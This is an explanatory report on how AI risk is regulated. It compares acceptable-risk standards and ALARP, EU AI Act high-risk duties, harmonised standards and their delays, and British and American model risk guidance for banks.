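The final text therefore answers the criticism only in part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred "technically feasible", but thought it would be practicable only alongside the Parliament's other references to reasonableness. Article 9(5) lacks those references. Elsewhere, Article 9 limits its scope to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. It also calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, according to *Article 09*, an online copy of the final text. A provider could cite these passages to argue that cost matters, and a regulator could reply that an expensive redesign is still technically feasible.

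The difference could be large. Suppose the forklift company could instead remove the risk by redesigning the trucks, at a cost of £2 million a year. That is 20 times the benefit, and British law would probably excuse the company from the redesign if nobody's individual risk was above the limit. If the trucks were a high-risk system under the AI Act, a literal reading of Article 9(5) would require the redesign. HSE criticised this kind of rule in 2001, writing that if it were applied everywhere, furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clean as those that produce medicines.

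Requiring only what is feasible can also be too lenient. A company might do everything technically possible and still have a dangerous product, which is why Article 9(5) separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested using ALARP instead, because it lets companies consider cost but favours precaution when cost and risk are hard to compare.

### As safe as a person

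Comparing an AI system with a person avoids putting a price on harm. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, for example, refers to a "careful and competent" human driver. But someone still has to choose which person to compare the system with. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system should match the average human or the best one.

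They use the example of software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, they think it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors, who already refer suspicious moles, a lower standard may be enough. A system might also need to be better than a person because patients find its decisions harder to challenge. If nobody did the task before, there is no human performance to compare the system with.

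The choice of measure also matters. One skin cancer app claimed an accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy would also be right 99.8% of the time while missing every melanoma.

An average can also improve while some people become worse off. Suppose that 1,000 people have melanoma, of whom 900 have light skin and 100 have dark skin. Dermatologists miss 10% of the cases in each group, or 100 in total. A new program misses 40 of the people with light skin and 30 of those with dark skin. The total falls to 70, but the miss rate for people with dark skin rises from 10% to 30%. Dermatologists would have correctly diagnosed at least 20 of those 30 people.

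Rejecting the program would protect those 20 people but lead to more missed cancers overall. Here it is better to use the program only for people with light skin and send the others to a dermatologist. The total then falls to 50, and neither group has a higher miss rate than before. But the provider can find this solution only if it tests the groups separately, and a small group may provide too few cases for a reliable result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this is especially likely for combined groups such as Black women, even when the test data contain enough women and enough Black people.

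In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain a year, which is within the range that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers "broadly acceptable". But tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, so HSE acted against those landlords. In its guidance, HSE tells companies to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. An AI provider could similarly assess the risk to the group that its system serves worst.

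### Who chooses the limit?

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider, as *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a page by the British standards body BSI, confirms. The draft does regulate how the provider chooses those levels, with clauses on management's policy for setting the criteria and on updating them, and an annex on the evidence behind them. An auditor can therefore check whether the provider had reasons for its limit, but has no official number to compare it with.

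Critics object that this leaves a public choice to private companies, which save money when they set a looser limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the European Commission once called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". They doubt that standards bodies can make that judgment instead, because their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The public can comment on drafts, and in Germany the consultation on CEN-CENELEC's draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. But many civil society groups lack the money or standing to influence the result.

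The draft also tells providers to consider the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice. This gives some protection against a company whose limits are far looser than everyone else's, but less protection if the whole industry becomes more lenient. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, in order to compete with OpenAI. HSE is more careful, and warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice.

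The usual answer is that no single limit fits all uses of AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "uniform thresholds cannot work", because the uses and their harms vary so much. A missed cancer and an unfair job rejection can't be measured in the same unit, and even the same melanoma program may need different limits in different clinics.

This is a good argument against one number for all AI, but not for letting each company choose its own. HSE's limits on the risk of death apply across very different industries, and a regulator could apply similar ones to deaths that AI causes. For other harms, it could set limits for one use at a time, such as the share of urgent X-rays that a sorting tool may miss. British MPs have called for defined thresholds for AI. Setting them would take expertise and time, and some would soon need revision. But public limits would only have to rule out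 the worst risks, as HSE's do. Under HSE's system, companies must still reduce other risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Can a company trade off fundamental rights?

Some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a fundamental right, such as privacy, is a contradiction, because a right is supposed to protect people even when violating it would be useful. On this view, a company could not offset discrimination against some applicants with faster hiring for everyone else.

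*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that some trade-offs are possible and that the law already makes them. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Courts regularly weigh one right against another and sometimes put a monetary value on a violation. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Money is a poor measure of harm to freedom of expression or democracy, so the paper suggests ranking interferences with these from mild to severe.

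They also propose looking at severity before probability. If a company multiplies the two, a grave violation can look like a small risk because it is unlikely. By contrast, the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions. The ban does not depend on an estimate of how often these systems cause harm. Gasiola and colleagues add that when a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. This resembles HSE's upper limit on the risk of death, above which benefits no longer count.

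Their examples of trade-offs, however, show legislators and courts balancing rights, which does not establish that a company may do so in its own risk management file. The company also has an interest in finding the risk acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever definition makes its risk look smallest. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of their ethnicity, the risk per application looks tiny, but a tool that handles 500,000 applications a year would discriminate against 50 people annually. Or the provider might test 100 applications, find no discrimination and record the risk as zero, although such a test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, which would make risk hacking harder.

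The draft standard has an annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's contents list, its topics include the scope and strength of a right, who must respect it, and the extent of an interference. The annex is informative, so companies can comply with the standard without following it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no other EU product standard of this type has had to cover fundamental rights, so outside assessors will have little experience to draw on. It expects them to face new difficulties in assessing these rights.

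## How does the European Union's AI Act turn risk management into law?

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and allows others only if the provider manages the risks and documents this before the system goes on sale. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider itself checks whether it has met these requirements. European standards are meant to specify what is good enough, but most of them are late. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

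### Bans, high-risk systems and the rest

The Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, changing some of the dates below.

| Group | Example | Main type of rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Prescriptive | 2 February 2025 (two newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
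| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | Management-based | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Reading X-rays | Management-based | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots | Prescriptive | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Filtering spam | Almost none | – |

Every provider and deployer must help its staff learn about AI, which is the one duty that applies even to the last group. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

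Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment, as it can for lifts, toys and medical devices. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

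The 2026 amendment narrowed the first route. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger passengers. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the driverless forklift trucks in the earlier example would now come under machinery law. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

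The bans are mostly prescriptive. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, however small it believes the risk to be. But the two newest bans are partly management-based, because compliance can depend on how well a company manages risk. They cover AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore has to anticipate misuse, add filters or other controls, and correct the failures that users report. If it doesn't, it can face the penalties for breaking a ban.

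The duties for high-risk systems also combine required risk management with fixed rules, but they are mostly risk management. Providers must manage risks under Article 9, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, build in logging, inform deployers, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves most of the methods to providers but fixes some details. For example, two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

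The transparency duties are closer to simple instructions. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and deployers must label deepfakes. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for these duties. Providers of generative systems on sale by then had four more months to make their output detectable as artificial.

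### Taking a hiring program to market

Suppose a company with 60 employees has built a program that ranks job applications. Under the rules that apply from December 2027, the company must complete the following steps before it sells the program.

The Act first classifies the program. Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only converts CVs to a common format. The exception never covers systems that profile people. Ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling, so this program is high-risk. A company that relies on the exception must still register the system and record its reasons, which an authority can ask to see. Because borderline cases are common, the Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes.

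The company then needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for running the work. Article 17 requires these to cover design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after release and incident reports, and to set out who is responsible for what. The risk management file for the hiring program is one product of this system. The Act used to let only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, follow some of these requirements in a simplified way. The amendment extended this option to small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises, so the hiring company may qualify.

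The next requirement is a technical file that describes the program's purpose, design, data, tests and risks in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the program complies. Smaller companies can use a shorter form, which the Commission must produce.

The company does the conformity assessment for this program itself, through an internal check. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical file shows compliance with the high-risk requirements, and that its design process and monitoring match the file. Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the program goes on sale, but a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market, can demand the file later.

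The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the program complies. It adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and registers itself and the program in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years. After release, the company must monitor the program and report serious incidents.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change, such as a regular update within set limits, does not count as substantial if the company planned it and described it in the original file. Planning updates early is worthwhile because a company that retrains its model every month could not easily repeat the whole assessment each time.

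### When an outsider must check

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of system and often on which standards the provider has followed.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
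| Regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires; if that law offers self-assessment to makers who follow standards, they must also follow standards or specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements |

A notified body under medical device law would normally assess the X-ray tool and check the AI requirements in the same procedure. Notified bodies for products can already do this if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

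The Act therefore doesn't reserve outside checks for the uses with the most serious consequences. A provider can assess its own program for deciding who receives welfare benefits, while the provider of an emotion recognition system needs a notified body if it has no standards to follow. According to the Act's preamble, the use of outside assessors is limited in an initial phase because professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety. That concern is reasonable for a certifier who has never assessed discrimination, but it leaves the assessment to a provider who may never have done so either and who wants to sell the product.

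### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for breaking a ban, €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €140 million, €60 million or €20 million, depending on the breach.

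For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The amendment extended part of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for neglecting a high-risk duty falls from €15 million to €3 million, but the maximum for breaking a ban stays at €35 million.

National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as regulated products. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and fine a company for each day it refuses to comply.

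### How a standard acquires legal force

The Act states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Legislators set these "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

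The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

This citation creates a "presumption of conformity". A system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. The European Commission, in its FAQ on the standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

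Suppose a cited standard set a minimum of 200 applications from each sex for testing hiring software. A company that met the minimum could point to the standard, and an authority that thought 200 was too few would have to show that the program still broke the law. A rival that used 150 applications and a better statistical method might have an equally fair program, but it would have to persuade the authority without the standard's support. Most companies would therefore test on 200, even though the standard is voluntary.

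JTC 21 therefore has considerable power over what the Act means in practice. If it writes a lenient clause, providers throughout the EU can rely on that clause. Its work also determines whether the maker of a biometric system can avoid assessment by a notified body. The EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although no parliament votes on their text.

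The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, as a way to satisfy Article 17, because the standard's concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. But the Commission says that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the drafters followed the proper procedure and the result matches the law. Because the Act requires only that risk be "acceptable", standards with a wide range of technical content could match it.

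### One standard ready, the others late

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

The hiring company can now use the standard to show that it has the procedures Article 17 requires, but not that its program is fair. The presumption of conformity with Article 17 does not cover the separate requirements on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, and the standards on those subjects were still unfinished in late 2026.

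Work on the standards had been going badly for some time. The Commission first requested them in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final Act, and had to amend the request in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The risk management standard will still miss the target, as it is due in March 2027.

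### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without standards, a provider could in principle have complied by working out for itself what the law required, but it would have had no presumption of conformity to rely on. Many countries had also not yet set up the authorities that would supervise providers. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities led to the postponement and made compliance more expensive than expected.

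The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. Accounts give different adoption dates, partly because the Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, voted on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, with a date of 8 July. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

Annex III systems gained 16 months, until 2 December 2027, and systems in regulated products gained a year, until 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027, the Commission will have about eight months to review and cite it before the first deadline. EN 18286 took only three months to go from adoption to citation, so the timetable is feasible, but another delay like the last one would use up most of the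 margin. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps. It had no plans at that stage to write its own binding specifications, which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate.

The postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a system qualifies if even one unit is on the market by then. If the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

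The exemption for systems released before the deadline may matter little for software that changes often, because a significant redesign ends it. But it gives companies a reason to leave an old model alone even when a redesign would make it safer. It also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline, although the law is meant to make them look for problems before release.

### The complaint about closed standard-setting

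Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of the AI standards and that the public could not see who was responsible for them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

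Outsiders can learn little about the committee's work. The Commission replied that even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations. The trade union confederation ETUC leads a group that tries to make the committee more inclusive, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

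The Commission defended most of this, arguing that drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the public can't claim a right to see them as law. It said that publishing preparatory documents would also harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which holds the copyright in its standards and sells them through its members. The Commission considered it reasonable for industry to take an active part, since companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards.

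It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission has no official figures, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients, the kind of tie the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. It is also hard to tell from a head count who has the time to draft. However, an organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, so large companies do not control every important position. Consumer representatives have experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

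The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the argument about drafts. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants.

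The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work. But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to encourage more open procedures, and made several suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. The standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules.

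During the inquiry, CEN and CENELEC had explained their transparency practices in a summary that the Commission attached to its February reply. In their October 2025 statement, they cited newsletters, workshops, surveys and a public consultation on every draft. They also said that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

This addresses the complaint about participation better than the complaint about secrecy, because readers of a newsletter can't tell which company's employee proposed a clause. The emergency measures also weaken the public consultation, because when the standards bodies skip the formal vote, they leave the comments they have received for the next version of the standard. If a civil society group found a serious flaw in a draft, the Commission would then have to either refuse to cite the standard or give legal force to a text that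 still contained the flaw.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the Commission's proposal to replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting. The Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require the standards bodies to publish minutes and affiliations, which the Commission can currently only encourage.

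## What does "carefully managed" risk mean to British regulators?

For most AI in Britain, "carefully managed" risk means whatever each industry's regulator can demand under the laws it already enforces. Britain has no equivalent of Article 9 of the EU AI Act. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, relies on a general duty from 1974, and the government's security code for AI is voluntary. Large banks face the most detailed expectations. Their supervisor wants them to keep a list of their models, have each one checked by people who did not build it, monitor the models' results, and name a senior manager responsible for all of this.

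The phrase "carefully managed" comes from the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the press release for its March 2023 white paper. The white paper itself states that risks should be "continually identified, assessed and managed". A company that studied the risks thoroughly before release and never looked at them again could claim to have managed them carefully, but not continually.

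### A principle without legal force

The UK government asked existing regulators to apply the white paper's five principles but chose not to put the principles into law. It worried that rigid requirements would hold back AI businesses and slow its own response to new technology. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed this was unnecessary.

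By December 2026 Britain still had no general AI statute, although self-driving vehicles had their own Act. A regulator cannot fine a company for breaching the principle of safety, security and robustness alone. It has to show that the company broke a law, such as the one on workplace safety or data protection. People harmed by an AI system also have to rely on existing law, because the white paper created no new rights or routes to redress.

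The white paper bases regulation on how AI is used rather than on the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop needs less control than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. The government declined to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, since some of it is only used to detect superficial scratches on machinery. It also allowed regulators to consider the harm from not using AI, such as when a hospital rejects a diagnostic tool that would help patients.

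The drawback is that one product can fall under several regulators, none of which is responsible for all its risks. For a program that ranks job applicants, one regulator enforces data protection law and another enforces equality law. Both could examine the program without establishing whether it works reliably.

### How regulators use their existing powers

HSE has the simplest task, because the Health and Safety at Work Act covers any work activity. A warehouse company must reduce the risk from its forklift trucks so far as is reasonably practicable, whether a person or a program drives them. HSE can therefore act against a dangerous driverless truck without a new law. But the Act sets no test for the software, so inspectors have to judge for themselves whether the company could have made it safer.

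For security, the government published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should work out how an attacker might tamper with the system, protect its data and models, check their suppliers, test before release, and keep updating and monitoring the system after release. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. ETSI wrote it separately from the standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act, so a company can't assume that following it satisfies the Act.

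*AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of ten regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird in early 2026, describes audits of AI recruitment tools by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, and some had collected millions of profiles from job sites and social media without the users' knowledge. The ICO made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. But the audits were voluntary, so companies with worse practices could have refused to take part.

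Regulators find it easier to punish a breach of a fixed rule than poor risk management. In November 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images from photographs. The fine was for failing to check users' ages, so Ofcom did not have to decide whether the company had managed its risks well.

### One loan model in a large bank

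The most detailed British version of risk management is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and sets out expectations rather than detailed legal rules.

SS1/23 covers nearly every model a bank uses for business decisions, but only at banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had consulted on a wider scope but narrowed it in its final policy, *PS6/23* (2023). As a result, SS1/23 covers a simple statistical forecast at a large bank but may not cover a small lender that makes every decision with a neural network.

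Suppose a bank in scope builds a machine-learning model for personal loans (the figures here are invented). The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank refuses anyone above 6%. The bank makes 100,000 loans a year. The model predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default, at a cost of £3,000 each, so the expected loss is £6 million a year.

The bank first enters the model in an inventory. The entry records the model's intended use, what staff actually use it for, its assumptions and known weaknesses, and who checked it and when. Comparing intended and actual use should show, for example, whether the credit card team has started using the loan score to set card limits. The entry also gives the model's "operating boundaries", which for a statistical model are the range of data the developers built it on. If those data come from years when interest rates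 were below 1%, the bank should assume that the model is less reliable when rates reach 5%.

A single inventory for the whole bank also shows which models depend on each other. The loan model might feed a model that estimates the bank's losses in a recession, so an error in the first would spread to the second. Since April 2026, the PRA has expected banks to assess the models they use in such stress tests against SS1/23 as well, according to Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

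Next, the bank puts the model in a tier according to its importance and complexity. Importance depends on how much money and how many customers are involved, and on how much the bank relies on the model. Complexity depends on the data, the method and how well people can understand the results. The loan model would probably be in the top tier, and a model that forecasts visitors to a branch in the bottom one. The tier determines how often and how thoroughly the bank checks a model. Because a development team might prefer a low tier, someone independent has to reassess the tier.

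The bank then asks people who did not help build the model, and who have no stake in its approval, to validate it. They might notice that the developers trained it only on past borrowers, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the new model would accept 10,000 people a year whom the old system would have refused. The bank has no evidence of how such people repay, even if the model performs well on past loans, so the validators could recommend a limit of 1,000 such loans until the bank sees whether they are repaid. Whoever approves the model is responsible for ensuring that the bank acts on the recommendation.

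These validators usually work for the same bank as the developers. The PRA suggests giving them separate managers and incentives, and expects internal auditors to check that they have enough expertise and standing to object. This goes further than Article 9 but is less independent than a review by an outside body.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. Suppose the board has set a 2.5% limit on defaults, and interest rates rise. After a year, 3% of borrowers have defaulted, which costs the bank £9 million instead of £6 million. If the bank waited for these figures, it would lend on bad predictions for a year, so it should also watch for earlier signs, such as missed first payments.

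When the model crosses the limit, the bank has to find out why and decide whether to recalibrate or rebuild it. Meanwhile, the bank can restrict the model's use or adjust its predictions. If the bank multiplies every prediction by 1.5, it will refuse anyone whose original prediction was above 4%, rather than 6%. SS1/23 calls for an independent review of such adjustments, because a rough correction can become permanent if nobody is responsible for removing it.

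One senior manager has overall responsibility for this system. The bank should choose the most senior person in charge of the risks from its models, and it must include the responsibility in that person's formal job statement. The manager's duties can include making sure that validators are independent, that the bank has enough staff and computing systems, and that it fixes problems promptly. Naming one manager makes it harder for a bank to blame a failure on a committee, but the model's developers and users keep their own responsibilities.

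If the bank bought the model from another company, it would still have to make sure that the seller's checks met the bank's own standards, and monitor how the model performed on its own customers. That may be difficult if the seller keeps its code and training data secret.

### Whom do the bank rules protect?

SS1/23 mainly protects the bank and the financial system. The PRA defines model risk by its possible consequences for the firm, such as financial loss, legal breaches and damage to its reputation. If the loan model wrongly refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid and earned the bank £200 each, the bank loses £200,000, far less than the extra £3 million from the defaults. For some of those people, though, the refusal could be the more serious error.

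Discrimination counts under SS1/23 because it could break the law and because the PRA lists bias among the factors a bank may consider when rating a model's complexity. But applicants depend more for protection on equality law and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers.

Banks must assess themselves against SS1/23 at least once a year and report any shortcomings to their boards. They don't routinely send these assessments to the PRA, but must be able to produce them on request. This resembles the internal check under the AI Act, except that banks already have supervisors who know them.

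### The United States loosens its version

The best-known American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, though many descriptions of AI regulation still cite SR 11-7. Two other bank regulators adopted the same text, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

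The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers much the same steps as the British text but is less demanding. The British column below draws on SS1/23 itself and on the Prudential Regulation Authority's summary page, *SS1/23* (2023).

| | Britain, SS1/23 | United States, 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Banks with permission to use their own capital models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
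| If a bank ignores it | It must record shortcomings and plan to fix them | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| List of models | Expected | Described as common practice |
| Validators | No part in development and no stake in approval | Quality of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Responsible person | A named senior manager | Clear roles, but no single named manager |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Covered if they meet the definition of a model | Excluded |

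The American approach to validation has some merit, because a separate department that does not understand a model will not find its faults. The guidance still calls for reviewers who are independent enough to be objective. But a close colleague of the developer may hesitate to delay a launch. A bank that ignores the guidance also faces no criticism unless it breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe.

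The exclusion of generative AI leaves the largest gap. The American regulators say they excluded it because it is new and changing quickly, and they leave each bank to choose its own controls. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, mentions that the agencies plan to ask for information about it. Until they issue guidance, American banks have detailed guidance for statistical models that score loans, but not for chatbots that explain those decisions to customers.

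### Testing with the regulator, or waiting and seeing?

The FCA has decided against special rules for AI and applies its existing rules on governance and customers. It also helps companies test their systems, and in September 2025 it launched a live testing scheme in which they work with FCA staff while testing AI in real-world conditions. The bank in the example could use the scheme to find out how customers respond to the loan model's decisions before it uses the model for everyone.

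Bird & Bird report that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has told companies the regulator will "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and will be concerned only about "egregious failures that are not dealt with". This could encourage companies to report problems early, which any regulator that relies on their information needs, but it could also encourage them to take risks with customers that they would otherwise avoid. The FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026. Companies may have been behaving well, or the FCA may not have found the cases in which they weren't.

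In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much senior managers need to know about the systems they are responsible for.

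The FCA argues that its rules are technology-neutral and already cover AI. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, made the same argument about the whole British system in November 2025, telling Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK". The FCA has announced a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it is developing with the ICO.

This doesn't fully answer the committee, because a rule can apply to a company that doesn't know how to comply with it. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a loan, the senior manager needs to know how much testing would have been enough, and a general rule about treating customers well doesn't specify that. Live testing can help the companies that take part, but the others benefit only if the FCA publishes what it learns.

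### A bill to relax rules for experiments

The government has come close to proposing a law on AI several times. In *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, published in February 2024, the Conservative government set out its first ideas for binding requirements on developers of the most advanced systems. But MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* reported that the Labour government's legislative programme of May 2026 left the wider questions open.

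In October, ministers proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill. The addition would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported the same month that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

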